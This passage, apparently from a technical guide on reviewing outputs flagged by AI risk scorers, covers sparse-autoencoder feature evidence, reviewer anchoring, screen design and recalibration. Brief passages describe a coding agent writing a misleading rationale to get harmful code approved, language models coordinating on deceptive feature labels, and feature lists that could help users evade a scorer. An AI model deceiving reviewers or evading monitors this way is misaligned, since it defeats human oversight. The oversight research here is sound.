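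Reviewers can inspect the arithmetic, but the list still comes from a language model, and nothing shows why the model included a given effect. Li and colleagues had 126 crowd workers rate the items on such lists. Eighty-six workers rated lists from the larger models that supplied the training data, and 40 rated SafetyAnalyst's own. When workers gave a clear opinion on SafetyAnalyst's lists, they rated the affected person or group plausible 76.5% of the time, but the harmful effect only 54.4% of the time.

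Even so, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 score of 81.2% on public benchmarks, almost level with GPT-4 and well above WildGuard's 71.7%. The two results are compatible because the score is the sum of a very long list. Multiplying the averages gives about 200 harmful effects and about as many benefits for a harmful request. Mistakes in a sum that long probably cancel to some extent, but not for a reviewer who reads only the top three items. Writing the lists is also slow, taking about 6 seconds per request, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware.

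### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers use it because a single entry of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things, so a reviewer couldn't interpret a list of the largest entries.

The process starts with the activation vector x at one token. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' *DECODE* (2026), which studies one layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-9b, x has 3,584 entries. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector f, with 16,384 entries:

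f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second is large when many features are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. After training, fewer than 1% of features are typically active on any token. This is meant to make each feature stand for a single concept, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

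The features come without names, so another language model has to describe them. For each feature, Dugan and colleagues collected 10 documents in which its activity ranged from none to very high, and marked the words that activated it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a description of at most 20 words.

To get a score for a whole text, the scorer takes each feature's highest activation at any token and combines these numbers using weights fitted to labelled examples:

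log-odds = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

A feature's contribution is its weight times its activation. The review screen can list the features with the largest contributions, describe each one, and highlight the token where it activated most strongly.

An operator who already has an ordinary probe can use the autoencoder to explain it. If dᵢ is the column of W_dec that belongs to feature i, the probe's value at one token splits into

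w·x = w·b_dec + sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(x − x̂)

Feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ). The last term comes from the part of x that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so no feature accounts for it. If this term is large, the list of features explains the score poorly, so the screen should show the term too.

Using features doesn't seem to make a scorer that uses little compute worse. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared several monitors for a version of GPT-4o. Their data included 2,610 passages that experts labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. They found that probes on autoencoder features outperformed probes on raw activations, although they mention earlier studies that found little or no benefit in many settings.

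When the operator can use more computation, they recommend prompted probing. This method puts the passage into a prompt with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and applies a probe to the resulting activations. It needed fewer labels than the other probes and generalised well. Using the model's own answer to the question was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better when they had enough training data. A prompted probe doesn't by itself produce a list of readable features, so an operator who wants one may have to accept lower accuracy. Even the autoencoder probes worked best with about 1,000 features, far more than a reviewer could read for each output.

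### A false alarm from a numbered list

Suppose one of the 2,000 flagged outputs in the invented month explains how to remove limescale from a shower. It has six numbered steps with quantities of vinegar and water, and it warns the user never to add bleach because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Three features are active:

| Feature description | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
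| Numbered steps with quantities | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Names of household chemicals | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Toxic gases | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Constant | | | −7.8 |
| Total log-odds | | | 2.2 |

The score is σ(2.2) = 0.90. The feature for the answer's layout contributes 6.0, which multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 400. Without that feature, the total would be −3.8 and the score would be 0.02.

A reviewer can label the answer harmless just by reading it, but without the feature evidence would probably guess that the mention of toxic gas triggered the scorer. That guess would be mostly wrong, because removing the toxic gas feature alone still leaves a score of 0.65. With the evidence, the reviewer can report a specific fault, which probably also affects recipes and furniture instructions, and the operator can look for it when refitting the weights.

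This conclusion is justified only if the feature drove the score, its description is right, and numbered steps have no bearing on harm. Any one of these can be false even when the other two are true.

### Whether the feature drives the score

When the scorer is a weighted sum of features, the contributions are exact. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the log-odds by 6.0. The effect of changing the text is less certain. Rewriting the six steps as a paragraph might leave the feature partly active, or weaken other features as well.

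Dugan and colleagues tested this on detectors that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They took 500 human and 500 AI documents from each of two datasets and had a language model rewrite them, removing one described feature at a time. They compared each feature's average effect on the score with the effect they expected. On academic peer reviews, the rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81, and the score moved in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of features. On a broad mix of texts, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62.

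The rewrites were fairly imprecise, which may explain part of the shortfall. For one detector on the mixed texts, they shifted other features by 0.22 on a normalised scale, nearly as much as the targeted feature (0.25).

Another test checked whether the lists left out anything important. A model was given the list of active features and rewrote AI texts three times in a row to remove them, after which 60% to 100% of the texts got past the detectors. Simply asking for the text to sound more human worked at most 8.7% of the time. This is decent evidence that the lists cover most of what the detectors use. It is also a reason to keep feature evidence away from users, who could use it to evade a risk scorer in the same way.

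The method carries over to risk scorers more safely than the figures do. Authorship often shows in a text's wording and punctuation, which are easy to edit. But removing a harmful feature may require changing the text's meaning, and the rewritten text may then deserve a different score.

Evidence that a reviewer would naturally pay attention to, such as a "major" severity grade, can have almost no effect on the verdict. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the severity grades on SafetyAnalyst's lists, so that a minor effect might carry the grade of a major one, the F1 score on one test set went from 88.8% to 89.1%. Shuffling the likelihoods instead lowered it to 76.6%.

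The opposite can happen when several features share one concept. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. If ten features for poisons each contributed 0.5 to a score, together they would add 5.0, but none would make the top three in the table above. Grouping features with similar descriptions before ranking them would help show their combined contribution.

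A feature that drives the score also needn't be what led the monitored model to write the output. Zhang and colleagues found that features closely associated with a trait in the input did not always have a matching effect when amplified inside the model, so they kept only those that shifted the model's answers steadily when turned up or down. A reviewer who sees "deception" at the top of the list has learned what drove the score, but would need a similar experiment to conclude anything about the model's motives.

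### Whether the description is right

The standard check on a description is simulation, in which a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be in each of several new texts. Dugan and colleagues used 50 documents per feature and scored each description by the rank correlation between predicted and actual activation. They then built detectors only from features whose descriptions scored above 0.7. With this restriction, one detector's F1 on a held-out test set fell from 88.9% to 80.9%. Another detector, whose autoencoder they had trained further on the kind of text it would classify, stayed at 92.2%. An operator who wants readable evidence should probably do that extra training first.

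Simulation can give a perfect score to a description that is too broad. For example, a feature might be active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description "the name Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check on a subset of features, about half had nearly perfect descriptions and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A reviewer may not notice that a feature's description is too broad, because the description still fits the text whenever the feature is active. The description misleads when the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature described as "instructions for making explosives" responds only to instructions in English. A reviewer who doesn't see the feature listed beside a German text might wrongly take its absence as evidence that the text contains no such instructions.

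When language models both write and grade the descriptions, errors they share can also go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models coordinated to write deceptive feature labels. In their own system, DECODE, an expert reads 20 text examples that activate a feature, compares them with descriptions from three different models, and records whether the descriptions fit. If they don't, the expert decides whether the models missed a pattern or the examples have no pattern to describe. A classifier learns from these verdicts and eventually labels the remaining features. DECODE shows the expert typical cases first, then uncertain ones, and finally cases where several classifiers disagree.

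Three researchers each used DECODE for about two hours on the same 16,384 features. In their final results, 45% to 51% of features had good descriptions and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. Better prompts for the describing models would not help with the incoherent features, because the fault is in the autoencoder.

These percentages are uncertain because each researcher gave a final verdict by hand on only about 100 features, and the classifier supplied the rest. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the verdicts on 233 features using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible verdicts. The manual verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. Combined, each researcher's session reached 0.37 to 0.41, only slightly better than the 0.36 from automatic scores without human help. Pooling all three researchers raised the score to 0.62,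 mainly because manual verdicts then covered the whole test set. The reference answers are not an independent standard, because one of the paper's authors produced them with Claude Opus 4.8.

The experts identified 67% to 87% of the features without a pattern, while the automatic scores, at DECODE's default thresholds, identified only 10% and rated 58% as well explained. A stricter cut-off would presumably rate fewer that way. Still, it seems unwise to show reviewers a description only because another model scored it highly. If half of a scorer's descriptions were wrong, independently of one another, only one in eight lists of three descriptions would be entirely correct.

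One of the three researchers read the descriptions before the examples and later had to reverse three verdicts. In one case the description was "missing". The researcher looked for that word, found few matches and rejected the description, then noticed that the examples expressed the same idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". The two who read the examples first did not have this problem. This suggests that reviewers who read the feature evidence before the output may make similar mistakes.

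### Whether the feature bears on harm

A feature can drive the score and have an accurate description, as "numbered steps with quantities" does in the invented case, and still be irrelevant to harm. Somebody has to judge relevance, but they can do it once per feature instead of once per output. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, had GPT-4o mini do this for toxicity. For each feature, it summarised the ten passages with the highest activation and decided whether they concerned toxic behaviour. It marked a feature for questions about robbery and burglary as relevant, and one for the word "According" as irrelevant. The paper describes the model's marks as largely consistent with human judgements.

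It also marked a feature for cheating in exams as relevant to toxicity. Many operators would disagree, since what counts as harm depends on their policies. For a scorer with 1,000 features, operators could have people decide which ones are relevant. The researchers who used DECODE took just under a minute to judge whether a feature's descriptions fitted, and at that pace one person would need about two working days to review all 1,000.

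However, a mark on a feature does not establish whether an output is harmful. The robbery feature may well be active in a crime novel or a news report, and irrelevant features can appear beside harmful outputs. Suppose the numbered-steps feature contributes most to 500 of the month's 2,000 flagged outputs, and 30 of those 500 are harmful. Precision in this group is 6%, compared with 38% (570 of 1,500) for the other flagged outputs. A reviewer who dismissed all 500 because of this feature would be right about 470 and miss 30 harmful ones.

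Irrelevant features like this one can get large weights because they predict the labels in the training data. All the detectors that Dugan and colleagues trained on peer reviews were nearly perfect, and the features showed a likely reason. One of them, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Dugan and colleagues hesitate to call such a feature spurious, because a formatting habit can be a real sign of AI authorship. It would be more clearly spurious in a risk scorer, since punctuation doesn't make an answer dangerous. If the harmful examples in a benchmark shared a layout, a scorer could do very well on it by detecting the layout, and the feature list would be one of the few ways to notice.

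### Harms without a feature

Feature evidence is much better for finding false alarms than for finding misses. A false alarm has a high score, so some features must have raised it, and a reviewer can judge whether those features matter. If the scorer has no feature for a harm, that harm adds nothing to the score and doesn't appear in the evidence.

Suppose an answer in the invented month gives a parent a dangerously high dose of a common medicine, in friendly, fluent prose, and the scorer has no feature for wrong doses. If no other feature is active, the log-odds are −7.8 and the score is 0.0004, the same as for a typical harmless output. The answer doesn't enter the queue, so it is one of the month's 400 misses. Even if a random audit selects it, the space for evidence will be empty, as it would be beside a correct answer about the same medicine, so the reviewer has to know the right dose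 or look it up.

SafetyAnalyst failed in this way on a benchmark prompt that asks for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, which can cause botulism. Its list of effects omitted the physical harm to the babies. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to limits in the model that writes the lists. The list may well have included other, more generic harms, and a reviewer could have mistaken it for a complete analysis.

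Sometimes the autoencoder has a feature for the harm, but the scorer gives it no weight because it was never active in the labelled examples. This gap is easier to close. *Less is Enough* compares the features active in a large collection of relevant texts with those active in the training data, then has a language model write new examples for the missing ones. Training on these examples raised a toxicity detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of sensitivity, from 39% to 63%. Training on the full human-annotated dataset gave 50%. The comparison would still miss any harm that the autoencoder has no feature for.

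## How the review screen changes the label

Operators use labels to check a scorer's numbers, so the labels need to be independent of the scorer. They stop being independent once the reviewer has seen the score. A reviewer who reads "0.9" above a list of alarming features may call a borderline output harmful when the text alone would not have convinced them. This is an example of anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. An operator who then compares labels with scores will find good agreement, but some of it exists only because the reviewers saw the scores.

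### How copied verdicts flatter a scorer

Suppose the scorer gives all 2,000 flagged outputs in the invented month a score of 0.9. Reviewers see the score, and in a fifth of cases they copy the scorer's verdict without judging for themselves. They judge the rest correctly. All 400 copied verdicts are "harmful", as are 480 (30%) of the other 1,600. Reviewers therefore label 880 outputs harmful, which is 44% of the queue instead of the true 30%. In general, if reviewers copy a share a of the verdicts and the true precision is p, the labels give a precision of a + (1 − a)p.

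Copying the scorer's verdict also makes random audits underestimate how many harmful outputs the scorer missed. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.0004 and copies the verdict "harmless" in a fifth of cases overlooks a fifth of the harmful outputs in the audit. The estimate then averages 320 misses instead of 400.

| | True value | Value from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 44% |
| Gap between the score of 0.9 and the precision | 60 points | 46 points |
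| Missed harmful outputs | 400 | 320 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 73% |

Every error in the table makes the scorer look more accurate than it is. A recalibration map fitted to these labels would lower the score to 0.44, when it should be 0.3. If a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for stopping an output is 0.4. The operator would therefore stop all 2,000 outputs, although letting them through is the better choice. Collecting more labels on the same screen would make the operator more confident in 0.44 without bringing it closer to 0.3.

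Copying the AI's verdicts can improve the labels while making them useless as a check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked facts in text written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average rater 75.1%. A rater who copied every AI verdict would have produced more accurate labels than the average rater, but anyone who used those labels to check the AI would have concluded that it never made a mistake. Reviewers should probably take an accurate score into account when deciding what to do with one output, but they shouldn't when their labels will be used to test the score.

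### Visible reasoning and missed mistakes

Feature evidence shows reviewers why a score is high, so it should help them notice when the reason is a bad one. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea in four experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the weights behind the predictions, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used either two features or eight.

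In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights followed theirs, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments were unusual, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. For the one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result. For the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model, perhaps because the apartment wasn't unusual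 enough.

The likely cause is too much information. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared. People busy reading the weights may overlook something strange in the case, and a reviewer with a long transcript and a list of ten features could easily miss something strange in the transcript.

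Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a study with 1,626 people that is closer to content review. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Most earlier studies had used AI systems that were much better than people, so any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would look useful. In one of those studies, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

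People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate on beer reviews, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those cases right, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious enough to make participants wary. Highlights may therefore help reviewers reject an obviously wrong flag, such as the one on the limescale answer, but mislead them on borderline outputs,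 where the operator most needs an independent opinion.

### Quotes without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested the parts of an AI's explanation separately to see which ones help. The AI searched the web, picked out quotes, wrote its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The score was based on how many of up to 50 runs reached the same verdict. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave people the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. On these hard cases, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

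They then compared ten screens, each with its own group of about 72 raters. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the hard cases for six of them:

| Screen | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than no help |
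| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments | no significant change | no significant change |

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Reasoning and a verdict improved accuracy more when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the gain. Raters relied on them too much despite several on-screen warnings that the AI's summary and evidence could be misleading.

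A verdict by itself caused no significant loss, but a verdict with a confidence score did. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so calibrating a score evidently doesn't stop it from influencing the people who see it.

The quotes also improved the combined system. When raters with quotes judged the hard cases by majority vote and the AI judged the rest, 91.3% of all verdicts were right, compared to 89.3% with unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the raters with quotes included people from the earlier rounds.

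In a later round, after more practice, unaided individual raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. Quotes no longer made a significant difference on the hard cases, and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than those without aid. A screen that helps new reviewers may make experienced ones less accurate, and an operator who tests it only once won't notice.

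### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Professionals can resist a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff who used a risk score when deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The staff changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

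*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises the study and gives the probable reason. The tool had miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and the screeners could look up the correct information in their own data systems. It also distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the invented month, errors of commission produce the 280 extra "harmful" labels, and errors of omission hide a fifth of the misses in the audit.

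The studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but it seems important that the hotline staff and the raters who saw quotes had information about the case that didn't depend on the system's verdict, while the people who saw weights or highlighted words mostly got information about how the model had reached its answer. Feature evidence is also largely about how the model reached its answer. It helps reviewers find out what is wrong with a scorer, but to judge the case they probably need the full conversation, the logs and the operator's policy more.

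### The agent's own account of its work

Reviewers of AI agents may also read an explanation from the agent they are checking. Carlucci and colleagues describe a coding agent that submits its changes with a rationale. Reviewers read the rationale before or alongside the code, and tend to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of working out for themselves what it does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers too, because it doesn't depend on time pressure.

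Carlucci and colleagues derived this hypothesis about reviewers from companies' public documents, with a language model suggesting some of the candidate patterns. They did not observe reviewers and had no data on how strong the effect is, but the hypothesis fits the experiments on explanations. Their method assumes that nothing in the system is deliberately working against the controls. An agent that wanted a harmful change approved could write its rationale for that purpose, which would presumably make the problem worse.

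Hiding the risk score would not solve this, because reviewers would still see the agent's explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor sessions after they end, and Help Net Security puts OpenAI's delay at about 30 minutes, so a reviewer may already have approved the code before the score arrives. A better screen would show the request and the code first, and the agent's explanation only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict.

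Even the surrounding code may not be independent of the agent. Carlucci and colleagues point out that as agents add code, tests and documentation to a codebase, reviewers increasingly compare an agent's new work with its old work. If the agent consistently misses a certain kind of error, its tests may miss it too. Marking which files an agent wrote would at least show the reviewer how much of the context came from the agent.

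### Judging before the score appears

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to ask reviewers for a label before showing them the score. In the third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants estimate all twelve prices before hearing about the model, then revise their estimates afterwards. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments, although this compares separate experiments. They may have noticed the unusual apartments before the weights distracted them.

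In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several cognitive forcing techniques, which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, typically by requiring a decision before the advice appears. These techniques reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations did, but people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others, so an operator can't assume that the same screen will protect every reviewer equally.

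Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to screen design. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence. The explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

If the screen stores one label from before the reveal and another from after it, the operator can use the first to check the score and the second to decide what happens to the output. The pair also shows how much the score influences reviewers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

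weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The result is 0 if people ignore the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the scorer's verdict. If reviewers in the invented month first label 1,400 flagged outputs harmless and then change 280 of those labels to "harmful", the share is 20%. Some of these switches may be right, for example if the reviewer had missed a dangerous line and found it through the evidence. To find out, the operator can ask an expert who hasn't seen the scores to judge a random sample of the switched cases.

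Hiding the score isn't enough if reviewers know that every output in the queue scored high. Mixing in outputs from the random audit fixes part of this with little extra work, since somebody has to read them anyway. With 1,000 audited outputs added, the invented queue would have 3,000 cases, about 20% of them harmful. Reviewers could still guess that an obviously harmless output, such as a soup recipe, came from the audit. Unflagged outputs that scored just below the threshold would be harder to tell apart from flagged ones.

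### What people take a score to mean

A screen that shows the score also has to make clear what it means. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked 21 volunteers to explore a website that rates AI models on four kinds of risk and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Twelve gave a positive answer about missing evidence.

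The study used a small convenience sample and measured what people thought they understood. Its scores also described whole models instead of single outputs. Still, reviewers could easily make a similar mistake with a risk score. They may take 0.9 to mean "probably harmful" without knowing that only 30% of outputs with that score are harmful, or that the scorer has no feature for wrong medical doses.

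A plain frequency would be clearer, such as "of the last 100 outputs with similar scores, reviewers labelled 30 harmful". It should count only labels given before the reveal, because otherwise verdicts that reviewers copied would feed back into the number on the screen. The frequency would also anchor reviewers, this time towards "harmless", so it should also appear only after the first label.

### Evidence against the flag, and how much context to show

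A screen can also show reasons to doubt the flag. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, people tended to follow a wrong AI less when the screen highlighted words for both possible answers than when it highlighted words only for the AI's answer. In the main study, they also tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, but neither design made them significantly more accurate overall.

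Jain and colleagues got a similar result with opposing arguments. Raters didn't rely on the AI too much, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. That screen had twice as much text as the next longest one, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, so a shorter and better version might work. The evidence so far suggests that counterarguments probably reduce copying without improving individual verdicts much. Less copying would still help an operator who uses the labels to check the scorer.

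For a scorer built from features, the easiest counterargument to produce is a list of the features that lowered the score. That list would be empty for the limescale answer, because all three of its active features raised the score. The best evidence against the flag is in the text, where the words "toxic gas" appear in a warning never to add bleach. A reviewer who saw only the highlighted words could mistake the warning for instructions to make the gas.

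*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests whether models that read images respond safely. In 287 of its 1,181 scenarios, each with an image and a request, something looks alarming but the context makes it harmless. Li and Liu chose the scenarios deliberately, so this doesn't show how often such cases occur in real traffic, but they are a good reason to put highlights inside the full text instead of showing excerpts.

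Long agent sessions are harder because reviewers can't read every session in full. If the screen opens at the passage that raised the score most, the scorer also determines what the reviewer reads, and the reviewer may miss harm elsewhere. Showing everything at once has a drawback too, since people who saw all eight weights in the first two apartment experiments made the largest errors. A reasonable compromise is to open with the user's request, the agent's actions and their results, and let the reviewer expand the rest. Jain and colleagues used expandable menus similarly.

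### An adjudication page that shows everything

EviSafe describes the web page on which people corrected doubtful records in the benchmark. The page shows one scenario at a time, with the image, the request, the proposed decision, the written evidence for that decision, the source of the risk, altered versions of the scenario, quality warnings and notes. GPT-5.4 had written the evidence and helped to set the proposed decisions. The reviewer can edit any field and click "Save & Next", or skip a poor record, which removes it from the benchmark.

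Reviewers changed the label on nearly every record they kept, even though this layout seems likely to favour the existing label, because accepting it takes one click and changing it takes more. Of the 64 records on the page, they removed 19 and kept 45, while the number of scenarios labelled "safe" rose from 289 to 332. Removing records can't raise that number, so at least 43 of the 45 must have changed from unsafe to safe.

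People can still disagree with a verdict they can see. But an earlier step had marked these records as needing manual review, and the page displayed the warnings, so reviewers had good reason to expect mistakes. Li and Liu automatically accepted the other 1,136 selected scenarios, which had not been flagged, after a spot check of 23. A reviewer who sees a high risk score is in nearly the opposite position, because the screen gives them a reason to trust the verdict. The page's permanent log of edits is worth copying, since it lets the operator count how often reviewers overrule what they see.

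### What the reviewer records

Calibration needs a yes-or-no label, because a reliability diagram plots the share of outputs that are harmful. A severity scale contains more information, which can help an operator estimate the loss from a miss. EviSafe uses four levels, according to whether a model should answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse. An operator can convert severity ratings to yes or no later by choosing a cut-off. The cut-off has to stay the same from month to month, or the scorer's calibration will seem to change when only the definition of harm has changed.

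More detailed labels are also harder to agree on. Li and Liu compared GPT-5.4's judgments of 200 records with human judgments. The model and the humans agreed on 92.5% of decisions about a response, 88.0% of judgments about where the risk came from, and 84.3% of judgments about the evidence.

A "cannot tell" button seems especially useful when reviewers can see the score, because a reviewer who is forced to guess has little else to rely on. Jain and colleagues gave raters this option but asked them to avoid it, and counted it as a wrong answer when computing accuracy. That makes sense for comparing screens, but an operator collecting labels would do better to accept "cannot tell" as an answer and decide separately how to treat it in the statistics.

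Asking for a reason makes copying harder, because a reviewer who has to select the passage that makes an output harmful will have trouble if there isn't one. Reasons also reveal verdicts that are right by luck. EviSafe used GPT-5.4 to judge 12,459 model responses. It found that the tested model made the right decision but missed or misreported something important in 29.8% of them, and made the right decision with mostly correct evidence in 9.8%. Human reviewers may do much better than these models, but a label of "harmful" without a reason doesn't show whether the reviewer had the right evidence.

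Reviewers mark wrong features to help repair the scorer, so they should do it after their first verdict. It helps to have one mark for a description that doesn't fit the text, which someone has to rewrite, and another for a feature that fits but has no bearing on harm, whose weight someone has to reconsider.

### A screen for the limescale answer

Suppose a reviewer sees the limescale answer on a screen designed this way. The first page shows the user's question, the full six-step answer and the operator's rule on dangerous substances. It has no score, highlights or other sign of whether the scorer flagged the answer. The reviewer can choose "harmless", "minor harm", "serious harm" or "cannot tell", and must select a passage for either kind of harm. The reviewer chooses "harmless", and the system saves this label permanently.

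The second page shows the score of 0.90 and the share of similarly scored outputs that reviewers called harmful before seeing the score. Below that, it lists the three active features and their contributions, with the numbered-steps feature at the top. The page highlights the matching words in the full answer and has an empty space for features that lowered the score. The reviewer keeps the label and marks the numbered-steps feature as accurate but irrelevant to harm.

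The operator uses the first label for calibration, the final label to release the answer, and the mark to look for other answers the scorer flagged because of their layout. If the reviewer had changed the verdict on the second page, the system would have kept both labels.

### Blind review as a test

An operator whose screen already shows the score from the start can measure its influence without rebuilding anything. Each month, the system picks a random 200 of the 2,000 flagged outputs and hides their scores and feature evidence. Reviewers label the other 1,800 as usual. If they copy a fifth of the verdicts they see, they will call about 30% of the blind cases harmful and 44% of the others. The standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points would be hard to miss. The share of copied verdicts is then

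a = (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.2

Weaker influence takes longer to detect. If reviewers copy one verdict in twenty, the gap is 3.5 points, about the same as the standard error. Hiding the score on half the queue would lower the standard error to 2.1 points, but the operator would still need roughly three months of labels to detect the gap reliably. The operator should also compare the two groups within narrow bands of scores, because reviewers probably copy most often on borderline outputs, and the resulting gap could be lost in an average over the whole queue.

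The test shows whether the score changes labels, but not which labels are better. Any comparison also has to allow for disagreement between blind reviewers. Emmerson and colleagues checked two model reviewers against people who hadn't seen the models' grades, and the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. In Li and Liu's comparison on 200 records, the two human annotators also didn't know GPT-5.4's judgments or which model had written a response.

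A screen that asks for a label before showing the score gives the operator a blind label for every case. But reviewers who see the score after each label may gradually learn what affects it and start to label cases accordingly. To check for this, the operator could have a few reviewers who never see scores. If the other reviewers' first labels move closer to the scores over several months and this group's labels don't, seeing the scores is probably the cause.

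Random audits turn up far too few harmful outputs to show whether reviewers copy the scorer's "harmless" verdict, so they need a different test. The operator can collect harmful outputs that the scorer missed in the past, mix them into the audit and show reviewers the real, low scores for a random half of them. If reviewers recognise 45 of 50 as harmful without the score and 36 of 50 with it, they are probably trusting the low scores too much.

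## Fitting the score to the labels

An operator can use reviewers' labels to fit a recalibration map, which leaves the scorer unchanged, or to refit the scorer, which can change how it ranks outputs but needs many more labels. Either way, the operator then has to choose a threshold.

Earlier calculations gave all 2,000 flagged outputs in the invented month the same score. Here the same queue has three bands of scores, and reviewers have labelled every output correctly:

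| Mean score | Flagged outputs | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 280 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 220 | 73% |

The scorer ranks the bands correctly, but its scores are too high in every band. The average score is 0.72, although only 30% of the queue is harmful. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume every output has its band's mean score.

### Platt scaling

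John Platt published the best-known recalibration map in 1999, for a type of classifier whose raw output isn't a probability. For scores between 0 and 1, the usual form is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·logit(s) + b)))

where logit(s) is the log-odds of the score. In other words, the log-odds of harm are a straight line in the log-odds of the score, with slope a and intercept b. The operator picks the a and b that make the labels most probable, which means minimising the log loss:

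log loss = −sum over labelled outputs of [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

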